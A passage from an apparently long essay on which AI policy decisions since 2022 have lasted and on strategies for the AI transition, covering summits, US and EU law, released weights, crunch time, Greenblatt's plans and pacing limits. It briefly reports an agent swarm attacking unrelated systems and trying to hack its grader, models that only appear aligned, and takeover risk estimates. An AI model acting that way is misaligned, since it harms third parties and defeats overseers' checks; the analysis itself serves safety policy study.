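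The weakest steps in the case for a self-enforcing constitution are probably alignment and leaders' willingness to bind themselves. Storage and surveillance are engineering problems with plausible solutions, but nobody has shown that an AGI's goals would stay the same through centuries of learning, and leaders may not want a permanent constitution. On willingness, MacAskill reasonably argues that rulers have very often tried to hold on to power and would have more reason to if they expected to live for centuries. But a ruler can want to stay in power without wanting to fix a set of values, and one who ruled for a thousand years might change their mind several times.

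Even if the estimate is right, a fall in variance measures how much becomes settled, and events that nobody intended could settle most of it. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against trying to improve the long-term future is doubt about whether people can. The political case histories give that doubt some support, since leaders at turning points often strongly influenced what followed but seldom got what they wanted.

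## Which AI policy decisions have lasted since 2022

Governments had very little policy on advanced AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have since held four international summits and passed several laws, and they have already reversed some of their decisions. We can now check how open those decisions were and what remains of them.

### The summit and the executive order of 2023

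Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose a summit and a public institute to test models rather than asking Parliament for a law or treating AI purely as an industry to attract.

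According to an essay by the AI policy writer Leicht, Sunak made these choices after repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. Such meetings worked in 2023 because politicians knew they didn't understand AI, and the few people who could explain it well could present their policy ideas along with the explanation. By early 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and many American conservatives associated safety rules with the Biden administration.

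The summits continued, but with a different purpose. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the title no longer included the word "safety", and Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. Nagar and Eaves report that participants at the 2026 summit in New Delhi signed commitments that encourage organisations to publish data on how people use AI. Britain's testing institute has lasted better. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Nagar and Eaves call it the world's leading institution for AI testing.

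Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. Biden could have waited for Congress, or relied on the voluntary promises that seven companies had made to him that July. An order was quicker than a law but much easier to undo. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

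Some of the work survived the revocation, including an American testing institute that Biden's officials had set up. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this testing to the Biden administration. Leicht argues that politicians usually can't roll back everything their opponents have passed, and CAISI fits that pattern.

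On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, call it a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach. Trump had postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked parts of the text (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The final version gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the draft (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Officials finished a testing framework in August, but the White House had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

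American AI policy changed direction twice in under three years, and the 2023 presidential order did not settle it. Building the testing institute was still useful, because the government already employed people who knew how to examine new models when a second president wanted it to.

### California's second attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. It would also have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

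This was a near miss even by strict standards. Both houses had approved the bill, so a different decision by one man would have changed the result.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own safeguards under this approach, while public bodies check what the companies say about them. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

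The veto therefore delayed California's transparency rules by about a year. Capoccia and Kelemen wouldn't count a decision as a critical juncture if someone would soon have made the opposite decision anyway. The veto may have mattered more for mandatory audits and the requirement to be able to shut a model down, since SB 53 includes neither. Even that isn't settled, because independent checks have reappeared in proposals before Congress.

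SB 53 remains in force, and Singer and colleagues report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They expect officials' first decisions about carrying it out, such as which companies it covers and how to sort through incident reports, to shape how California manages AI risks for years. This is plausible because companies will hire staff and design procedures around those decisions. But developers have had to follow the law for less than a year, and Singer and colleagues think it should not be treated as final.

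### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, like the one behind ChatGPT, were undecided until late in the negotiations. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no specific rules for them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed voluntary codes of conduct for the makers of these models. Negotiators agreed on binding duties that December after three days of talks, and the duties began to apply in August 2025.

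The Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a medical device. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the rest a year later. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies therefore could not be certain of the delay until six days before the first deadline. The amendment also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on apps that make fake nude images of people.

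The Act is the hardest to repeal of the laws described here, because repeal would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and most member governments. Yet one of its main parts has never applied to anyone, which a count of AI laws still on the books would not show.

The delay may also make the new dates less believable. A company that spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 gained little over a competitor that waited. If companies conclude that they are better off waiting, fewer will be ready in December 2027, and legislators will have a stronger reason to delay again. Levitsky and Murillo described a similar cycle in countries where people expect new rules to fail. One postponement doesn't show that Europe has entered such a cycle, and the next deadline will be a much better test.

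### Congress before and after the midterms

Members of Congress have changed their AI proposals far more than the laws they have passed. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they proposed the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

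Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation.

Two weeks later Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

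The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Four of these companies had also promised Biden in July 2023 that outsiders would test their models. More than three years later, American politicians were still choosing between promises and binding rules, so any window for that choice that existed in 2023 had not closed.

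Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but still judged strong AI legislation to have become much more likely.

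*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for the most advanced models. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Other main terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Obernolte, who co-led the first version, has not formally joined |
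| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Discussion draft, and the only proposal with a Republican sponsor |

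*The three main federal proposals on frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues.*

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Less than five months earlier, the FRONTIER Act had been promoted partly for its uniform national rules. The SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, welcomed that it lets Utah set its own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The laws that states passed while Congress was deadlocked may have contributed to this shift, since a federal bill overriding them would now meet opposition from several state governments.

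None of the proposals is law. Any bill that hasn't passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act only a month before that date. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but they will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Trump signed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing fast. The delay would also give Congress plenty of time to postpone the measures, as happened in Europe.

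Leicht's essay, written soon after the Paris summit, shows how hard it was to foresee any of this. Leicht doubted that Democrats would prioritise AI safety in 2026 or 2028, and advised the safety movement against another fight over a bill like SB 1047. These views were reasonable at the time, and Leicht acknowledged that an accident could change the politics. But within two years California had its law, several AI models had broken into other companies' systems, and members of Congress were proposing licences. An organisation that closed its policy office in early 2025 because it thought the window had shut would have missed these developments.

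### Models that nobody can recall

Unlike a law, which a legislature can repeal, an AI model cannot be withdrawn once its weights are public. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, rather than keeping them private and letting people use the model only through its own servers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown notices, but too many people already had copies. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

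The leak of the first LLaMA was irreversible, and copies will probably exist for as long as anyone wants to keep them. But the model soon mattered little, and few people have much reason to use it now that newer open models are far better. The example it set has lasted because many developers built tools and businesses on open models. Meta or any other company can still decide to keep its next model private.

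If a more dangerous model were released, such as one that could help someone make a deadly virus, it would remain just as useful for that purpose after better models came out. People would need better defences to reduce the risk.

Data centres are easier to undo than a leak but harder to undo than most policies. Their owners can switch them off, and the chips inside go out of date within several years, but the buildings and power lines last much longer. The United States and China have over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to Nagar and Eaves, and other countries can't quickly change that.

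Herrera (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that a computing system becomes hard to replace when other organisations arrange their work around it and can't take part without access to it, and that this dependence matters more than technical scale. His argument is conceptual, with no data on how often anyone has replaced such a system. A government could apply it before signing a contract with a cloud provider by measuring how much disruption its hospitals and tax offices would suffer if they had to switch.

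### What it takes to undo a decision

Companies have dropped their promises about as fast as presidents have dropped their predecessors' orders. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence, then disbanded the team ten months later. In February 2025 Google removed a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Companies have found it harder to change who controls them. When OpenAI planned to end its parent charity's control of its business, it had to deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the charity in control.

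| Kind of decision | Who can undo it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order | The next president | Trump revoked Biden's order in under 15 months |
| Company promise | The company's leaders | OpenAI disbanded its new safety team after ten months |
| State law | The legislature and usually the governor | SB 53 is in force, and other states have followed it |
| EU law | The Commission, the Parliament and most member governments | The AI Act is in force, but its high-risk duties start 12 to 16 months late |
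| Data centre | The owner, who loses much of what it cost to build | Use can change, but buildings and power lines remain |
| Released model weights | Nobody | People still have copies of LLaMA |

*How easily people can reverse different kinds of AI decision.*

Reversing public decisions has taken longer when more people had to agree to the reversal. The examples are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect. A campaigner can get an executive order by persuading only the president, but the next president can cancel it alone. A law usually takes longer to win because campaigners must first persuade the same legislators who could later protect it.

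Released weights are an exception to this pattern. One company can decide to publish a model, or one person can leak it, and governments cannot reverse the release. Failing to pass a law in 2024 delayed California by a year, but there might never be a second chance to stop the release of a truly dangerous model. The case for acting before a deadline is therefore much stronger for particular releases, and for the security that prevents leaks, than for AI legislation in general.

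### What four years can show

In the legal website Lawfare, Nagar and Eaves use Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to predict that AI will push countries' institutions further apart. AI affects each industry differently and changes faster than the law, so countries will have to rely on the institutions they already have. Access to AI is also very unequal, and governments disagree about what kind of technology it is. They expect the most divergence if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated in a few countries. If it advances slowly and spreads widely, governments will have time to learn from each other.

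The EU passed a broad law, while the United States relied mostly on orders and promises. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read the AI strategies of thirteen African countries. They found a strong emphasis on economic development in every strategy and rated six low on safety.

But the gap between Europe and the United States has narrowed since 2025, as Europe has delayed some of its rules and American legislators have proposed strict ones. Existing institutions also can't explain why American policy changed direction twice, because the constitution and the agencies stayed much the same throughout. Changes of president and a series of alarming incidents explain it better. Nagar and Eaves could fairly reply that the effects of the Black Death took centuries to appear, but then events since 2022 can't confirm their theory either.

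Iluobe and Selvan go further and write that the rules governments are making now will shape AI's course for decades. They assume this without testing it, which nobody could do yet, but the early record shows that governments change many of these rules within the first few years.

An institution's early failure is much more informative about its durability than its early success. Suppose an institution is equally likely to be durable, with a 2% chance of ending each year, or fragile, with a 20% chance. A durable institution has a 94% chance of surviving three years and a fragile one has a 51% chance, so surviving that long raises the probability that it is durable only from 50% to about 65%. If it instead ends within fifteen months, as Biden's order did, the probability that it was fragile rises to about 91%.

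Britain's testing institute turned three in November 2026. On these assumptions, it would have to survive until about 2038 before anyone could be 95% sure it was durable.

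## Strategies aimed at the transition period

People who focus on the transition worry less about how often governments reverse their AI policies, because they don't need proof that an institute will still exist in 2038 if it only has to work for the next few years. They want humanity to survive the transition with AI systems that still accept correction and without a small group having seized power. Whoever is in charge afterwards can then design lasting institutions.

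Those later designers, whether human or AI, should do better because they will know which early laws failed and which AI systems turned out to be trustworthy. Someone drafting rights for digital minds today has to guess what such minds will be like. Waiting has already helped technical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that pausing AI in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

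This case assumes that later people will still be free to choose and will want to choose well. A faction that used AI to win control would also be well placed to design lasting institutions, but it would design them to serve itself. "Under control" therefore has to mean more than AI obeying somebody. Thorstad's point that surviving a dangerous period is worth far more if safety follows also applies here. People working on the transition can leave the details of the later world to others, but they can't ignore who will hold power in it.

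### Crunch time

Cotra calls the short period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development "crunch time". Her advice to funders is part of a larger plan, in which companies and governments move AI labour away from making AI smarter and towards protecting people. She said in an 80,000 Hours interview that early systems able to automate a lot of research could help people align the next generation, which would then help with the one after it. Other systems would build defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, help adapt political structures, and improve how people make decisions together.

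Cotra points out that people have often relied on a dangerous technology for protection against that same technology. Cars, for example, helped criminals get away but also helped the police chase them. The police had decades to adapt, though, while crunch time might last a year. Cotra isn't sure of the length, and at one point in the interview she mentions windows of twelve months, two years and six years.

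The leading companies already intend to do something like this. Cotra says in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, a rebroadcast of the interview, that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely more on AI as it improves. But Wiblin noted in 2025 that none of them had committed to redirecting a stated share of its AI labour.

The share of AI labour spent on safety matters because a company can have far more labour and still do less safety work. If its AI labour grows tenfold while that share falls from 20% to 1%, safety research gets half as much labour as before, and research on making AI more capable gets about twelve times as much as before. A company whose closest rival is a few weeks behind would be under great pressure to let this happen.

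A stated share wouldn't be enough unless outsiders could check it. OpenAI, for example, disbanded the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. The companies have recently made other sacrifices. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. OpenAI has similarly delayed its own next flagship model. These steps are better evidence of willingness than a general promise, but they don't settle how either company will divide its AI labour.

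*We need breadth first AI safety plans* objects that company plans depend on too many things going right at once. It lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 plan to succeed. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43% (0.9^8). The real chance may be higher because the conditions are probably linked, since a company that meets one is likely to meet others. The criticism still gives funders a reason to prefer work that adds a second way to succeed, such as being able to contain a system that turns out to be misaligned.

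### Five levels of political will

How much anyone can do during the transition depends on who is willing to slow down AI development. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans, each suited to a different level of political will.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly |
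| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Run a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend its lead on alignment, then hand work to AI quickly and perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Get what safety research it can from AI with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None to speak of | Try to create more political will |

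*Greenblatt's five plans for reducing the risk from misaligned AI.*

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He favours work on Plans C and D over working mainly for Plan A because he considers both how likely each situation is and how much risk remains in it. He also stresses the role of the companies' leaders and staff.

An example with invented odds shows why that can favour the worse plans. Suppose the world has a 5% chance of following Plan A, where the risk is 7%, and a 40% chance of following Plan D, where the risk is 50%. Removing all the risk under Plan A would lower the overall risk by only 0.35 percentage points, while cutting the risk under Plan D to 45% would lower it by 2 points. However, successfully moving the world from Plan D to Plan A would lower the risk by 43 points, so a campaign that made this switch 5 percentage points more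 likely would also lower the overall risk by about 2 points. The choice between technical work and politics therefore depends on how much a funder can change political will, which Greenblatt's risk figures don't measure.

Political will has also grown since he wrote. Leaders of the two companies now ask for legal limits on AI progress, and Congress is considering serious bills. Plan B therefore looks less unlikely than it did in October 2025, though none of the bills has passed and a government can lose interest.

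Others have worked out the more ambitious strategies in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed its *AI 2040: Plan A* with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He offers it as a proposal rather than a prediction. It calls for roughly a decade of slower, transparent development instead of a race. The project's alignment roadmap covers a responsible company in a Plan C world. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the project considers the roadmap a very rough draft and includes many notes on what to change if events depart from its main scenario.

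### When to hand work to AI

Plans C and D both lead towards a handoff, in which people let AI systems do most of the safety research and eventually make most of the near-term decisions. The first systems to take over would need to be good enough to replace human researchers, honest about their results, and careful with problems beyond their abilities, but they wouldn't have to be much cleverer than people. People would therefore have to solve alignment only for systems near their own level, and could then leave the alignment of later generations to those systems.

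It is hard to choose when to hand over. If a company hands over to an AI system too early, that system may only appear to be aligned. If it waits too long, a less careful rival may build something more dangerous first. Suppose the risk of misplaced trust starts at 30% and falls by a tenth of its current level with each month of preparation, while each month adds 2 percentage points of risk from rivals. The company would do best to wait four months, because a fifth would reduce the risk of misplaced trust by slightly less than 2 points. The combined risk would then be about 28%, only slightly below the initial 30%. If an agreement cut the added risk from rivals to half a point a month, the company could wait about seventeen months and reduce the combined risk to about 14%.

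In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith names three "security factors" that correspond closely to the parts of this example. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI safely, which here determines how fast the 30% risk falls. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. Without it, nobody would know the risk was 30%. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back development when safety requires it, which the agreement between rivals provides.

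A civilisation that is strong in one factor can still fail because of another. Excellent tests help little if nobody will stop when a model fails them, and a long pause achieves little if researchers don't know what to work on. Carlsmith hopes that AI labour can strengthen all three factors by doing alignment research, improving forecasts, and helping governments negotiate and verify agreements. In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), he describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help a lot but can't yet overpower people. On this view, the aim is to stay in that range for as long as possible, which is a more precise goal than slowing AI down.

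However, AI may not be equally good at everything people need from it. A company can quickly tell whether a new training method makes a model stronger, but it is much harder to tell whether an argument about a model's goals is correct or whether a proposed voting system is wise. AI could therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and the company could leave the sweet spot before gaining much from it. A handoff to aligned AI systems could also go wrong if they helped people make large mistakes faster.

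### How long might the period last?

Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, as well as the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. She thinks the clearest sign of crunch time would be researchers visibly making discoveries faster, but that this sign would come late.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of record. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

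L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If L is in natural logarithms, e^L is the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between. GPT-3.5 had an L of about 0.99, or 2.7 options, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model had an L of about 0.76, or 2.1 options, and began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at an L between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

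METR fitted two straight lines to these data. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

There are several reasons not to extend the steeper line very far. It rests on a handful of recent models from one company. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then caught up by applying two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, progress should slow again when that backlog runs out. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the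 curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that the test set was small.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Conversely, broad capability indexes don't show the sharp break seen in the loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

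The broader measures have also sped up, though by much less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, at different times. On this reading, Anthropic's recent speed-up reflects the arrival of reasoning models there, not the start of a loop in which AI makes AI research ever faster. That fits the public data fairly well, but a single doubling would still cut two years of expected preparation time to one.

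How fast AI could advance from here depends partly on what drives its progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best in the world in some respects. Training them would have fallen below the main reporting threshold in President Biden's order.

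Chip factories and power stations take years to build, but AI can help find better algorithms, which can spread through a company in weeks. If Kaplan is right, the physical limits on AI progress are therefore weaker than many people assume. Researchers still need chips to test their ideas, though, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Data may be another limit, because AI might not be able to improve it as quickly as it improves code. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports small-scale experiments that combined training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

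All this makes a crunch time of a year or two plausible enough to plan for, but too uncertain to base the whole strategy on. The seven-fold figure is the most dramatic evidence, but also the easiest to explain in other ways.

### Safety that rests on limited ability

The pace matters more if today's models are safe only because they cannot yet do much harm. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

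Current safeguards may be enough only because today's models are still weak, so their success so far doesn't show that they are good safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. In Carlsmith's terms, safety progress and risk evaluation were both lagging behind capabilities, even though Anthropic takes them fairly seriously.

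Amodei draws a similar lesson from an incident earlier in 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but he worries that in six to twelve months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI seeming powerful, but his forecast agrees with METR's independent view of what provides the current margin of safety.

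The review provides perhaps the strongest argument for working on the transition now. The risk is low because today's models have limited ability, rather than because they are well aligned, so it will rise as models improve unless people make progress on something else that keeps it low.

### Buying time

One strategy is to lengthen the transition period. Amodei's first essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate limits on progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds legal speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without restraint. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused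 the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures catch up.

Pachocki suggests that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor them well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but notes that loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so companies could obey such a limit and keep making their models more capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still think a limit would help, but they point out that companies could also game it. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss and could still be extremely capable.

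Their greater concern is overhang, the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and a company that broke the limit or waited until it ended could use them all at once. If discoveries alone explained the recent pace and continued at 0.156 a year, eighteen months under a limit would accumulate about as much improvement as OpenAI made between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This is an upper estimate, because larger training runs explain some of the pace. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit algorithmic research as well, which would be harder to check than a model's score.

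Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A rule that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader. Such a rule isn't necessarily bad, but the leader's interest in it is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write it and check that companies follow it.

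### A misjudged date

In October 2025 Cotra expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. A year later, AI was doing a quarter of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. That is well short of what she described, but a foundation that had locked up its reserve until 2031 would now have reason to worry that the money would come too late. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog, a foundation that spent everything in 2027 could be spending too early.

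A funder that doesn't know when the window will close can limit the harm from bad timing by spending half of its remaining reserve each year. Cotra's shortest and longest windows are one year and six years, and this plan would spend 50% of the reserve in the first case and 98% in the second. Spreading the reserve evenly over six years would spend only 17% of it if the window closed after one year, while spending it all in the first year would leave nothing for the other five if the window stayed open. Spending half each year is never the ideal plan, but it avoids both of these outcomes. It also makes the fund build up the staff and contacts it would need to spend quickly.

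### Harms that don't wait for a crisis

Greenblatt's risk figures measure takeover by AI, so a world that followed Plan A and avoided a takeover would count as a success even if people then gradually lost their influence over governments and companies. Cotra's plan is broader, since it includes political structures and collective decisions. But in a hurried year, AI labour will probably go where people can quickly see results, such as finding security holes or testing vaccines, and no quick test can show whether citizens will still have any power over their government in thirty years.

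Slower harms could also weaken the transition effort. If officials lose the habit of checking what AI tells them, they will be worse at judging whether a handoff is safe. A transition fund therefore has reason to pay for some work on slower harms, even if its only goal is to reduce risk during the dangerous years. It could, for example, train regulators before those years begin, while they still have time to learn.

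### Emergency measures that stay

A short crisis can justify powers that people would otherwise refuse. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that fighting the dangers of AI by further concentrating political power is like burning down a house to unclog the kitchen sink. That is too harsh if the alternative is a high risk of takeover, but emergency powers can outlast the emergency. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that let police search homes without a judge's approval. Parliament extended it six times. When it ended two years later, a new law kept milder versions of several of its powers for a trial period, and in 2021 Parliament made them permanent.

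Expiry dates can work, though sometimes slowly. In 2001 the US Congress gave the FBI wider powers to demand business records and set those powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing them until they lapsed in 2020. Legislators could make renewal harder by requiring a larger majority each time, or by giving the decision to people who don't hold the powers.

Ending limits on AI suddenly is also dangerous, because unused progress, or overhang, builds up while they are in force. The longer a limit lasts, the larger the overhang and the stronger officials' reason for keeping the limit and the surveillance that enforces it. If a law sets only an expiry date, officials could have to choose between making the emergency permanent and allowing a sudden jump in capabilities. A safer law would state from the start how officials must relax the limit in steps, and what evidence of safety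 they need before each step.

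## Strategies aimed at a lasting condition

Officials who relax emergency limits on AI step by step need some idea of the conditions they are trying to reach. Some planners would settle much in advance, perhaps with a treaty that permanently divides the resources of space among countries. Others would prefer an interim arrangement, such as a fifty-year ban on claiming those resources while people work out a fair division. The ban would still need inspectors and penalties for violations, but its mistakes would be easier to correct than those of a permanent division.

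The best-known proposals from people who work on AI safety are for intermediate stages. They give much more detail about what people should do during those stages than about who would be in charge.

### Ending the danger first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an early proposal in an appeal for donations. MIRI (2017) started from a good long-term future and worked backwards, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before.

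Nobody knows much about what the best future would be like, and MIRI thought that anyone who rushed to lock one in would make catastrophic mistakes. People would therefore first need a "stable period" in which to improve their knowledge and judgement. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, because irreversible decisions made under such time pressure are likely to be terrible.

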